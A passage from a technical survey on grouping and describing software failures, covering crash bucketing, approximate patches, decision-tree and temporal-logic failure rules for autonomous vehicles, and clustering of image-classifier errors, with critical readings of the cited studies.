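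The tool assigns each new failure to a group by checking whether the failure's reason logically implies the group's reason, or the reverse. Suppose a group has the reason *x* > 5. A failure with the reason *x* > 8 joins it, because any number over 8 is also over 5. A failure with the reason *x* > 3 joins too, and the group's reason widens to *x* > 3. A failure with the reason *y* = 0 starts a new group. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the failures in a group may not share a cause. If one fault affected values over 5 and a separate fault affected values over 8, the tool could group their failures together.

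Lists need an extra step. If a program wrongly rejects zeros in a list of ten numbers, the tool at first gives ten unrelated reasons for the failures, one for each position. It can then replace the position with a variable to get a single reason that applies to any element. Pham and colleagues call this a heuristic and let users switch it off.

The tool also has to find the nearest passing run. Exploring routes in depth-first order would guarantee this, but it covers too little of a large program in the time available. The tool therefore searches for failures by any suitable strategy and switches to depth-first search only after it finds a failure. If time runs out before it finds the nearest passing run, it uses the closest one found so far, and the culprit constraint may then be wrong.

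Pham and colleagues tested the method on 21 programs, including 11 standard Unix utilities, with a limit of one hour each. The number of groups varied a lot between methods:

| Program | Failing tests | Groups by crash location | Groups by call stack | Groups by culprit constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` | 7,122 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| `paste` | 4,510 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| `ptx` | 3,095 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
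| `seq` | 72 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| `smallest` | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `pr` | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The method produced more groups than call stacks did on 12 of the 21 programs, and more than crash locations did on 10. Finer grouping helps only if the extra groups separate different faults, though Pham and colleagues present it as an advantage. In `pr`, two faults caused the six failures. Call stacks gave two groups, but the new method gave four because it split the failures from one fault into three groups. The program `smallest` is meant to find the smallest of four numbers but gives no proper answer when the smallest value occurs twice. The method split these failures into three groups, although they all have the same cause. The paper doesn't report how many groups across all 21 programs matched exactly one fault, so it doesn't show that the method groups failures more accurately than call stacks or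 crash locations do.

The descriptions also varied in quality. For `mkfifo`, the culprit constraint was that the second character of the first argument is `Z`, which correctly identifies the option `-Z`. For `pr`, one constraint was that the tenth character of the input is a tab. The program actually mishandles tabs and backspaces in general, so an estimate of exposure based on that constraint would count only a small part of the failure class.

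Grouping added at most 5% to the running time for most programs, but 34% for `grep`. These figures exclude the symbolic execution, which used the full hour for most programs. In a small study with 18 students, 12 rated the method very useful for debugging, while 11 gave that rating to crash location and 7 to call stacks. Eight found the method difficult or very difficult to use, mainly because it presented the reasons as formulas in an unfamiliar notation.

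### Grouping failures by what repairs them

A correct repair for one fault removes all the failures caused by that fault and no others, so it shows exactly which failures belong together. However, developers usually need the groups before they have a repair. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) therefore generates a rough substitute for the repair.

One example is a crash in SQLite, a widely used database, which tried to read data through a null pointer (a reference that leads nowhere). SQLite's developers fixed it by checking for an error earlier, while the database was analysing the query. The tool instead uses a debugger to find which variable was null at the crash, then inserts a few lines just before that point to end the program if the variable is null. This would be useless as a real repair, since the query still doesn't work, but it stops the same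 crashes as the developers' fix. The tool confirms that the original input no longer crashes the program, then runs all the other crashing inputs on the changed version and groups those that no longer crash with the original.

The change has to be narrow, because a patch that ended every run on its first line would prevent all crashes and put them all in one group. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for some data, are harder to patch narrowly. The crash often comes well after the bad write, and ending the program at the write would also prevent unrelated crashes later in the run. For these faults, the tool shortens the copied data to a single byte and lets the program continue.

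The two approaches can group the same failures differently. In the pricing function, if the tool counts the check for a zero divisor as a branch, the culprit constraints for the two crashes are *B* − *R* − 1 = 0 and *B* − *R* = 0. Neither implies the other, so Pham and colleagues' method would create two groups. Grouping by patch would create one, because a patch that ends the program whenever `kept` is zero at the division would stop both crashes.

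van Tonder and colleagues tested their approach on 21 faults in six projects, 18 of them involving null pointers and three involving overflows. For each fault, they mutated a crashing input for two hours to obtain more crashes, then gave these to three fuzzers to sort. They counted how many duplicate reports remained under each fuzzer's default settings, and how many remained after grouping by approximate fixes:

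| Fuzzer | Duplicates with its own grouping | Duplicates with approximate fixes |
|---|---|---|
| AFL | 754 | 1 |
| CERT BFF | 41 | 1 |
| Honggfuzz | 1,037 | 2 |

For 19 of the 21 faults, the approximate fix grouped the crashes exactly as the correct repair did. For the other two, a few inputs went on to crash elsewhere. Twelve of the faults were in one version of SQLite and four were in one version of a web browser, so the test also checked whether a patch grouped crashes from different faults together. None of the patches for these faults suppressed crashes from another fault. Generating and checking a patch took 18 seconds on average.

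That is strong evidence for these two kinds of fault, but the comparison with the fuzzers overstates the method's advantage. Two overflows account for 915 of Honggfuzz's 1,037 duplicates, because Honggfuzz identified crashes partly by the overwritten data. Van Tonder and colleagues also acknowledge that mutating known crashes probably produced more duplicates than ordinary fuzzing would. Someone must also write a template for each kind of fault, and it is hard to see what template would cover a program that finishes but gives a wrong answer.

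### Patches and comparisons by language models

Language models can write patches without templates. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did this in the final of AIxCC, a US government competition for software that finds and repairs security faults without human help. The system tries each new crashing input on the program with each existing patch, and treats the input as a duplicate if a patch removes the crash. In the final, this identified 65 of 122 crashing inputs as duplicates. Another 17 came from two faults that the system failed to patch, so it couldn't group them.

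The patches are less constrained than templates, and some were wrong. The organisers accepted 31 of the 42 that the system submitted. Most of the wrong ones were for faults that the organisers had not planted. Of the 14 patches for those faults, 10 stopped the crash without repairing its cause, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a lack of tests for the affected functions. One wrong patch caught the error outside the faulty code and returned nothing. Such a patch could hide other faults in the same code and group their failures together, although the three inputs that wrong patches marked as duplicates in the final were in fact duplicates.

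Even a correct patch doesn't always settle how many faults there are. In one program, the code that read the words `true`, `false` and `null` checked for one character too few in each. The organisers counted three faults, but the system repaired them all with one patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that deciding when faults are equivalent is "extremely subjective". A team therefore has to decide what counts as one fault before it can work out how rare a fault is.

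GPTrace uses a language model with less computation, and it doesn't run or change the program again after recording the crash. It converts each call stack and memory-error report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then groups the crashes whose numbers are close together. Herter and colleagues scored the groups by purity, which falls when a group mixes different faults, and by inverse purity, which falls when one fault is spread over several groups. GPTrace and stack hashing both averaged 98% purity, but GPTrace averaged 94% inverse purity, compared with 69% for stack hashing, so it split faults across groups far less.

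The purity figure is less impressive than it looks, because four of the 14 programs had only one fault and so couldn't score below 100%. For the program with eight faults, where stack hashing had produced 825 groups, GPTrace produced 22 with a purity of 83%. Herter and colleagues also note that the models' training data probably included information about these well-known programs. GPTrace can't separate failures whose reports are identical, such as the six from `power` and `factorial`. It also doesn't provide a condition for deciding which inputs belong to each group, so engineers would still have to derive one before they could estimate how often that class of failure occurs.

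### Where path conditions stop helping

Thirty independent branches in a row allow more than a billion routes through a program, and a loop can add another route with each repetition. Symbolic execution tools therefore explore only a small part of most large programs. They may miss whole failure classes, or the passing run that would have given the right culprit constraint.

The tools also can't model some code. Baldoni and colleagues list external libraries and non-linear arithmetic among the main obstacles. A common remedy is to run the program on ordinary values at the same time and follow the branches that run takes. This keeps the analysis from getting stuck in many cases, but it can still give a wrong path condition. In one of their examples, a function uses an external routine to replace a number with its absolute value, then reports an error if the result is negative. A tool that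 can't analyze the routine wrongly predicts that −1 will trigger the error, and it can't establish that no number will.

Path conditions are least helpful when a learned component makes the important decision. Suppose the car in the braking example uses a neural network to estimate the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, and brakes when the estimate exceeds 0.5. The path condition for the late braking would be that the estimate stayed at or below 0.5 for too long, which is true but leaves out darkness, distance and speed. A tool could analyze the network's calculations too, but it would then produce constraints on thousands of pixel values, which engineers couldn't interpret as a kind of street scene.

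Engineers therefore tend to group such failures by similarity. For example, *CAFD* (2026) estimates the number of faults by clustering misclassified images with similar features, and *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a language model's wrong answers by both the question and the error.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A language model judges whether each pair of failures it compares shares a mechanism, using an explanation of each failure, its trigger and what would have corrected it. A model then writes a description of each group, which the method accepts only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. This test resembles a check of precision and coverage, but the model that writes the descriptions also judges whether they fit. A path condition doesn't have this weakness, because anyone can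 run the program on a new input that satisfies the condition and see whether the program fails.

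## How are failure conditions learned from many passing and failing runs?

Engineers can learn a failure condition by running a system many times and looking for a rule that separates the failing runs from the passing ones. This method doesn't require the code, so it also works on simulated vehicles and neural networks, where path conditions are of little use. The rule depends heavily on which runs engineers collect and which properties of each run they record. If the failure depends on a property that nobody recorded, more runs won't fix the rule.

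### Learning a decision tree

*When does my Program do this?* (Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues, 2020) presents Alhazen, a tool that learns such rules for programs with text inputs. Like DDSET, it needs a grammar, an oracle and at least one failing input. The worked example is a calculator for square roots, sines, cosines and tangents that handles `sqrt(4)` correctly but hangs on `sqrt(-900)`.

Alhazen first turns each input into a list of features. It parses the input and records which parts are present, how long some of them are, the highest character code in each part and the value of any number. For `sqrt(-900)`, this gives 14 features, including that the function is `sqrt` and that the number is −900.

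It then trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction. Many questions would separate the two runs. This tree happens to test whether the number is at most −445.5, roughly halfway between 4 and −900, and predicts failure for every number that is.

Next, Alhazen uses the grammar to generate inputs that test this tree, such as `cos(-444.5)` and `cos(-446.5)`. The tree predicts that `cos(-446.5)` fails, but both inputs pass. Alhazen adds the two results to its data and trains a new tree, which moves the threshold to −673.25, halfway between −446.5 and −900. This tree is still wrong, but every round rules out some wrong trees. After 29 rounds, the tree predicts a failure if the function is `sqrt` and the number is 0 or less.

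Alhazen chooses its challenges by taking the conditions along each path through the tree and negating them in every combination. For the failing path in the final tree, it would try `sqrt` with a negative number, `sqrt` with a positive number, and another function with each kind of number. This is close to a controlled experiment because some of the new inputs differ from the predicted failures in only one condition.

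The class from the braking example (speed over 40 km/h, distance under 12 m and light under 20 lux) is one path in such a tree. Each of its three conditions can be met or not, so there are eight combinations to try. A run at 50 km/h, 8 m and 100 lux meets the speed and distance conditions but not the light condition. If the car also brakes late in that run, the next tree has to drop the light condition or raise its threshold.

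The calculator's final tree still contains a mistake that further rounds could not correct. It predicts that `sqrt(0)` fails, although the square root of 0 is 0. The grammar only allows numbers that start with a digit from 1 to 9, so Alhazen can't generate 0 or any other number between −1 and 1. Any threshold in that gap fits the tests equally well.

Trees can express numerical conditions that DDSET's patterns can't. For example, Alhazen found that a buffer overflow in the adventure game NetHack happened when a line in the configuration file had more than 619 characters. A DDSET pattern could show that the line can contain any text, but it couldn't give a minimum length.

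### How accurate are the trees?

Kampmann and colleagues ran Alhazen on 25 bugs, most of them in `find`, `grep` and Closure, for up to 40 rounds each. They then tested the trees on new inputs, half of which failed. The trees classified 92.0% of these inputs correctly, and 95.0% of the inputs they predicted would fail did fail.

Alhazen did worse when Kampmann and colleagues had it generate new failing inputs from its trees. On average, only 68.5% of the inputs that should have failed did. For the six Closure bugs, the average was 16%, compared with 97.5% in the test with ready-made inputs.

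The difference probably comes from how the researchers obtained the inputs. The ready-made inputs came from a generator that favoured the grammar choices in the original failing input, so they tended to resemble it. The new ones only had to meet the tree's conditions. One Closure bug occurs only when certain pieces of code are nested in a particular way, which none of Alhazen's features record. Inputs similar to the original often have this nesting, and 99.5% of the failures predicted among the ready-made inputs were real, compared with 4.5% among the new ones.

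Neither figure shows how precise a tree would be in use, where failures are usually much rarer than passes. The averages of 92.0% and 95.0% imply that the trees caught roughly 89% of the failing inputs and wrongly flagged about 5% of the passing ones. If ten of 10,000 inputs would fail, a tree with these error rates would flag about nine of them and some 470 harmless inputs, so its precision would be about 2%. Kampmann and colleagues suggest using the trees to divert dangerous inputs before they reach the program. That could be worthwhile for a serious security fault, but users would notice if the program turned away one valid input in 20.

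Some trees were inaccurate because the features couldn't express the cause. One `grep` bug occurs when the search pattern matches the text, and the tree for it was right only 66% of the time. A feature for "the pattern matches" would have helped, but Kampmann and colleagues had deliberately fixed their list of features before the evaluation. Choosing features afterwards makes good results too easy to get. For example, they point out that a feature called "will fail" would always give perfect results.

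Another `grep` bug affects every character whose lower-case form takes fewer bytes than its upper-case form. The tree Alhazen learned included only one such character, İ, the Turkish dotted capital I. It also included two conditions on input length that fitted the data by coincidence. The researchers had found only 25 failing inputs for this bug, and Alhazen learned from six of them. An engineer who took the tree literally would conclude that the bug affects a single letter, and might ignore it for any product not sold in Turkey.

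### Rules about what happens over time

A vehicle failure often depends on the order and duration of events, which a single speed or distance can't capture. Engineers can describe both with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities over time. STL has operators for "always" and "eventually", with optional time limits, so it can express conditions such as the light staying below 20 lux for two seconds.

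Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues combined this kind of logic with decision trees in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2018). They applied their grammar-based decision trees to simulated near collisions involving ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. An ordinary tree compares one number with a threshold at each branch, while a grammar-based tree can test any condition its grammar can express, such as whether both aircraft were climbing at some point in the ten seconds before they met. Runs with the same test results form a category with a readable description, so engineers can study the near collisions one category at a time.

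Trees of this kind sort runs already collected. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) instead search directly for a description of scenarios that make the vehicle fail and are also likely to occur, since simulated failures are often too improbable to matter.

In their simulations, a run is determined by a sequence of disturbances, such as another driver braking or noise in a sensor. A probability model assigns each sequence *x* a likelihood *p*(*x*). The score of a description is

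score = average of *p*(*x*) × (1 if the run fails, 0 if it passes)

over simulated runs that satisfy the description. A description therefore scores well if its runs tend to fail and need few unusual disturbances.

The search uses genetic programming, a method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 1,000 random STL descriptions and scores them. The better ones survive, some exchange parts, and others have a part replaced at random. After 30 generations, the search returns the best description.

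Scoring a description requires runs that satisfy it, and drawing random runs until one fits could take an extremely long time. Corso and Kochenderfer convert the description into limits on the disturbances and draw everything else from the usual probability model. If a description requires "A or B", their algorithm enforces only one of them and leaves the other to chance, which keeps the runs as ordinary as the description allows.

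### Failures in left turns and at a crosswalk

Corso and Kochenderfer tested the method on a simple simulated autopilot that turns left across the path of an oncoming car. At each step of 0.18 seconds, the other car could brake, accelerate, toggle its turn signal, change whether it intends to turn, or carry on normally. The model gave each moderate change of speed a probability of 1% per step, and each strong change or toggle 0.1%. In three starting positions, the search found these descriptions:

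| Case | Other car at the start | Description | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT1 | 29 m away, 10 m/s | It accelerates hard in the first two steps | 96.8% |
| LT2 | 29 m away, 20 m/s | It signals a turn at the start but drives straight on | 99.4% |
| LT3 | 43 m away, 29 m/s | In each of the first two steps, it signals a turn or brakes hard | 16.4% |

These descriptions point to recognisable weaknesses. In LT1, the autopilot starts its turn based on the other car's initial speed and doesn't account for the car speeding up. In LT2, it relies on the turn signal and pulls out in front of a car that isn't turning.

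For comparison, Corso and Kochenderfer used importance sampling, which here meant drawing rare disturbances as often as common ones. It produced failures in 0.8% of runs in LT1 and 0.18% in LT3. This comparison leaves out the simulated runs needed for the search. Thirty generations of 1,000 descriptions require about 30,000 evaluations, each with at least one simulated run. Importance sampling would find about 240 failures in that many runs of LT1, so the main benefit of the search is the description it produces.

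For LT3, even that benefit is limited, because only 16.4% of the runs that satisfy the description fail. The description is still about 90 times better than importance sampling at producing failures. The score allows such a low failure rate because it sets no minimum.

The failures are also less likely than they sound. The likelihood of 0.78 that Corso and Kochenderfer report for LT1 is the average probability of the disturbances in a run, which is high because nothing unusual happens in most steps. LT1 needs two strong accelerations in a row, each with a probability of 0.1%, so under the model it occurs in one encounter in a million. That estimate is also doubtful, because the model treats every step as independent, whereas a real driver who starts to accelerate usually continues for longer than a fifth of a second. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for two steps adds only about 1 m/s, which drivers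 do routinely.

The same method also found failures at a crosswalk, where the disturbances were the pedestrian's acceleration and errors in the car's sensors. In one version, the description required the pedestrian to accelerate at exactly 0.019 m/s² along the road and −0.026 m/s² across it throughout the run. In another, with noisier sensors, it fixed both accelerations and one sensor error. Every run that satisfied these descriptions failed, compared with 13% and 8% of runs under importance sampling.

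These failure rates are perfect, but the classes have a probability of zero. Under a continuous model, an acceleration can be close to 0.019 but has no chance of being exactly 0.019 throughout a run. The score favors such narrow descriptions because *p*(*x*) is a density for continuous quantities, and its average is highest when the description includes only the most likely failing values. Adding slightly less likely values would lower the score even if they all led to failures. Corso and Kochenderfer name better coverage as a goal for future work.

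This is not a good reason to dismiss the crosswalk failure. The two accelerations are so small that they shift the pedestrian's position by less than 15 cm in three seconds. If tests with nearby values also fail, the class is roughly "a pedestrian who crosses at a steady 1.5 m/s", which is very ordinary in traffic. If they don't, the failure may be rare. To find out, an engineer would have to replace the exact values with ranges and run the tests again.

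### Can people read the rules?

Researchers often choose STL because they expect people to understand it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that claimed formal descriptions were easy to interpret and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 people, including some from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 capture-the-flag positions, along with STL rules for how the blue team's robots would move. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or were impossible to follow. On average they answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%.

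Participants tended to say that the rules guaranteed a win. When the rules allowed a loss, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rules permitted. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, though participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

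This task is harder than reading most of Corso and Kochenderfer's results, because the rules in the experiment had between 17 and 49 symbols, while the description for LT1 has one operator and one condition. But the same mistake is possible with a failure description. An engineer can easily imagine a crash that fits LT3's description and assume that all matching runs end that way. The printed formula for LT3 also has no parentheses, so readers could think the other car must keep signalling or keep braking, but the grammar lets it signal in one step and brake in the next.

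Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to the formula. For a failure class, those examples should include passing runs that satisfy the description, because readers are likely to overlook such runs.

### Failing runs that aren't the system's fault

A learner treats every label from the oracle as correct, so if many failures are spurious, the rule it learns will describe the flaw in the tests. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), Jodat, Nejati and colleagues use this effect to identify spurious failures. Their failure models are readable rules learned from passing and failing tests, which engineers can check against what they know about the system. Suppose the learned rule is that a network controller fails whenever users request more data than the cable can carry. An engineer can tell immediately that no controller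 could pass those tests, which would be hard to notice from a list of individual failures.

Spurious failures, in which the tested car is not at fault, are common in driving simulations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from several studies of test generators. Other simulated vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents that AV-Fuzzer produced and 10 of the 31 that DriveFuzz produced. In one experiment that gave the other vehicles random positions and constant speeds, they caused all 1,109 accidents. A decision tree trained on AV-Fuzzer's accidents would mostly learn the conditions under which other vehicles hit the tested car.

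Repeated failures can distort a rule as well. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents, but only four were distinct scenarios. The other 48 differed from these only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive. A learner that treats all 52 as separate evidence will greatly overestimate the support for its rule.

Some passing runs are misleading too, because the car was lucky. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that joins a main road while another vehicle approaches at the same speed. If the area where they could collide extends 5 m on either side of the merging point, they crash only if their distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. An autopilot that ignored the other vehicle would therefore pass most random tests. A learner could produce the rule "fails when the distances differ by at most 10 m", which predicts the crashes correctly but doesn't show that the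 car never yields. Engineers might then mistake the failure for unlucky timing.

### Autopilots that don't follow simple thresholds

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed tests that avoid spurious failures by including only situations that the car can handle safely. In most of them, the tested car has to merge, change lanes or cross a road while another vehicle with priority approaches at the speed limit. A third vehicle stands still on the far side of the point where the two routes meet. The tested car can wait, provided that it has room to brake. It can go ahead safely if two conditions hold:

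*T* ≤ *a* / *s* and *B* ≤ *f*

Here *T* is the time the car needs to reach the meeting point when accelerating, *a* is the approaching vehicle's distance from that point, and *s* is the speed limit. *B* is the distance the car then needs to stop, and *f* is the distance to the stationary vehicle. The hardest case that still allows the car to go ahead is when both sides are equal.

Making *a* or *f* larger makes the situation easier, since any safe way of driving in the harder case remains safe. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls one test case more critical than another if the existence of a safe way to handle the first guarantees that there is one for the second. We would therefore expect an autopilot that passes a critical case to pass the less critical ones too. A rule like "fails when the approaching vehicle is closer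 than 30 m" depends on this expectation, because it treats everything beyond 30 m as safe.

Five of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested failed in some cases that were less critical than ones they had passed. For Apollo, a widely used open-source autopilot, this happened in 3.9% of the lane-change tests. The other four use a neural network for the whole driving task, and their rates were between 1.7% and 7.3% in the manoeuvres affected. Most failures were near the boundary between waiting and going ahead, where the autopilots tended to overestimate what the car could do. A threshold is a reasonable first description of these failures. The others are more dangerous to overlook because they are in the region that the threshold marks as safe.

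The detailed results for Apollo in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* show how complicated the boundary can be. In one set of tests, the car was changing lanes at 10 m/s while another vehicle approached from 60 m away. The outcome depended on the distance to the stationary vehicle ahead:

| Distance to the stationary vehicle | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 to 35 m | The car waited safely |
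| 40 to 55 m | Accident |
| 60 to 70 m | The car changed lanes safely |
| 75 to 320 m | Accident |

No single threshold separates the accidents from the safe runs, because a safe gap at most 20 m wide lies between two ranges of accidents. A decision tree could represent this pattern with more questions, but only if some tests fell inside the gap. Ten random tests between 40 m and 320 m would miss it about half the time, and the tree would then predict an accident at every distance over 40 m. Here the tree would be wrong about a few safe distances, which lowers its precision. If the gap had been a small range of accidents among safe runs, the tree would have classified a dangerous range as safe.

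Such patterns can arise because the other vehicle also reacts. When Apollo approached a main road at 15 m/s, it usually went ahead safely if the other vehicle was 65 to 80 m from the merging point, waited if it was 90 to 150 m away, and went ahead again at 160 m or more. Li and colleagues found that the nearer vehicle had no time to steer around Apollo, so it stopped and let Apollo in. A vehicle at the middle distances had time to move over within its lane, so it went first. Waiting for a vehicle that is farther away is odd behaviour, even though these runs weren't accidents, and a rule based on distance alone wouldn't explain it.

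An outcome can also depend on something testers would not think to record. Li and colleagues report that autopilots could pass a test, then fail it after the testers rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map without changing any relative distance or speed. If only those distances and speeds are recorded, the two runs have identical features, and any rule based on them must get at least one run wrong. Engineers could add the direction of travel as a feature, but only if they suspected it mattered.

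Extra vehicles can have a similar effect. LMDrive, one of the neural autopilots, merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 m from the merging point. When the testers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 m, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second vehicle shouldn't have affected its decision.

Whether a run fails can also depend on the car's recent history. In one test, the autopilot built into the Carla simulator started from 5 m/s, accelerated through a junction and got across safely. Partway through, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s with the approaching vehicle 20.75 m from the meeting point. When the testers started a new run from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the vehicles collided. A rule based on current speeds and distances would give the same prediction for both runs. All eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and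 seven of them when braking. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s if it started the run at that speed than if it had just slowed down from 30 m/s.

These findings come from simulations of open-source and research systems, so the failure rates may not carry over to commercial robotaxis. The findings are still a good reason to test learned thresholds well inside the supposedly safe region, and to repeat some tests with the map rotated or from the middle of an earlier run. Li and colleagues would prefer developers to build autopilots that behave consistently. They think this is possible with traditional design methods, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for an autopilot that is one large neural network.

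## What can be done when inputs are images or free text?

Images and free text don't come with variables such as speed or distance, so engineers have to find or create some before they can describe a failure class. They can group failures that a neural network represents similarly, generate images from scenes whose details they control, or ask a language model to describe what the failures have in common. All three approaches can produce a convincing description that is wrong. To check a description, engineers have to create new inputs that fit it and see whether these fail much more often than similar inputs that don't fit it.

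### Why pixels and words make poor variables

The braking example could use speed, distance and light because the simulator had set all three. A photograph of a real street has no such list of values. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is 12,288 numbers. A decision tree could split on these numbers, but a condition like "the red value in row 12, column 40 is over 190" might no longer hold if the same traffic sign moved a few pixels to the left.

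Text has a similar problem. DDSET's pattern `((<expr>))` worked because the calculator's failure depended on the form of the formula, but a chatbot's failure often depends on meaning. If a chatbot ignores negation, a pattern containing "not" would miss "without", "never" and "failed to", and would include harmless phrases such as "not only". A grammar of English wouldn't help much, because no single grammatical category covers every way of reversing a statement.

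### Grouping failures in a learned representation

A neural network can learn a short list of numbers that captures how images differ from each other. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) used such a network to test classifiers that recognise German traffic signs. The network compresses each image into 16 numbers and can turn 16 numbers back into an image. The possible values of these numbers form the latent space. The network receives the type of sign separately, so the 16 numbers can record features that any sign might have, such as brightness and size.

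To create a test, the method draws 16 random numbers, chooses a type of sign and generates the image. It then adjusts the numbers in 20 small steps, each in a direction that makes the classifier less likely to give the right answer. No number may move more than 0.5 from its starting value, which keeps the image fairly close to the original.

With this search, 75.9% of the tests failed on one classifier, compared with 7.8% for random numbers alone. On a more accurate classifier, the rates were 44.2% and 1.7%. Failure rates also varied a lot by sign. On the first classifier, 1,997 of 2,000 tests failed for "bicycles crossing", but only 2.6% failed for "no entry", which has a very distinctive shape and colour.

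None of these rates estimates how often the classifier fails on the road. Even the 7.8% depends on how far from the average image the testers let their random numbers range. When Speth and colleagues halved that range, 2.2% of the random tests failed, and when they doubled it, 32.8% did. Some of the failures may also be spurious, because the method assumes that every generated image shows the requested sign, and numbers far from the average can produce unrealistic images.

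The last step groups the difficult images with a density-based clustering algorithm, which finds places in the latent space where many failures lie close together and leaves isolated failures ungrouped. To check whether the groups correspond to real faults, Speth and colleagues planted a fault by training a classifier with wrong labels on images with bright surroundings, about 10% of the training set. For "no passing" signs, the method found a cluster of 385 failures close to the part of the latent space that represents bright surroundings. The clusters for the original classifier were all more than twice as far from it.

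That is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Speth and colleagues chose brightness partly because their network had already learned to represent it, and they identified the cluster by comparing it with a fault they knew about. Engineers looking for an unknown fault can't make that comparison. The method also can't find a fault that depends on something the 16 numbers leave out. Even on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs in 100 categories are less varied than street scenes, the network produced only blurred images, so the researchers couldn't test a classifier.

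Even a good cluster is only a set of points in a space whose 16 axes have no names. Engineers could check whether a new photograph falls near the cluster, but they couldn't look up in traffic or weather records how often such photographs occur. To get a symbolic description, somebody has to look at the images and put their common feature into words. For the planted fault, "bright background" would be right, but "low contrast" might fit the same images. The two descriptions lead to different estimates of exposure, since low contrast includes fog and bright backgrounds include a sign against a white sky.

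Clusters can also be much less distinct than a list of them suggests. *FailureScope* (2026) divides 1,253 difficult tasks for language models into 25 clusters, based mainly on which of 18 models failed each task. The clusters' silhouette score is 0.119, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means that a typical member is as close to a neighbouring cluster as to its own. Many tasks could therefore almost as easily have gone in a different cluster. The clusters may still reveal weaknesses that no single benchmark would, because most of them combine tasks from several benchmarks.

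### Generating images from known scenes

Engineers who generate their own images can avoid the naming problem, because they know what they put in each scene. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) described traffic scenes in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. Each description leaves some values open, such as the time of day, the weather, and the model, colour and direction of a car. The video game Grand Theft Auto V rendered the scenes, and a neural network had to detect the cars in the images.

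For each of four kinds of scene, the researchers learned rules from 950 images, using decision trees and a method called anchors. An anchor starts from a single case and looks for conditions that are enough to give the same outcome in similar cases. They then added each rule to the scene description and generated 500 new images. The best rule for each kind of scene gave these results:

| Scene | Rule | Failures without the rule | Failures with the rule |
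|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts across a traffic island | The car is within 8.84 m, is a "Pranger" and has an x coordinate of at most −200.76 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a junction | The first car is within 11.3 m, the time is 7:30 or later and the weather isn't "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge in front of a rising sun | It is 8:00 or earlier in "neutral" weather, one car's heading is at most 218.08° and another car has little red in its colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
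| A car swerves into the lane while another crosses the middle line | Three cars are of particular models, and two of them have colours in narrow ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The first rule is useful because few engineers would have guessed that the network had more trouble with near cars than with distant ones. Engineers could now look for close-up images of that car model in the training data, and estimate how often a car appears within 9 m.

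The last rule is much less useful. It raises the failure rate more than fivefold and has moderate precision, but it has almost no coverage. The scene description picks each car from 14 models and each colour value uniformly from a range, so only about one scene in 180,000 would meet all six conditions. The researchers had 950 training images, so the rule probably describes one failing scene and others very similar to it. Kim and colleagues report that their failure rules generally caught very few of the failures in a separate test set, and sometimes none.

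Kim and colleagues tried four ways of learning rules for each kind of scene, and the table shows only the one that did best on the new images. For the last scene, a rule learned in one of the other ways produced failures in 9.9% of images, slightly less than with no rule. In the second scene, the game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera, and the network mistook them for cars. The researchers could neither remove the pedestrians nor record their presence, so no rule could include them.

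These rules describe failures on simulated images, which may differ from failures on real ones. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a tool that starts from real photographs instead. SEDE was built for networks that monitor a driver's face. It first clusters the failing photographs by which parts of the network mattered most for each answer. For each cluster, it searches for simulator settings that produce similar failing images, then for settings that produce almost the same images without a failure. Finally, it learns a rule that separates the two groups of settings. For example, an engineer might learn that the network fails when the driver's head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees.

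SEDE produced rules for 26 of 31 clusters. For one of the others, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images for each rule and compared them with random simulated images:

| Network | Failures in random images | Failures in images that satisfy a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head position, simpler simulator | 13.0% | 20.2% to 93.8%, depending on the rule |
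| Head position, more realistic simulator | 14.8% | 33.4% to 66.0% |
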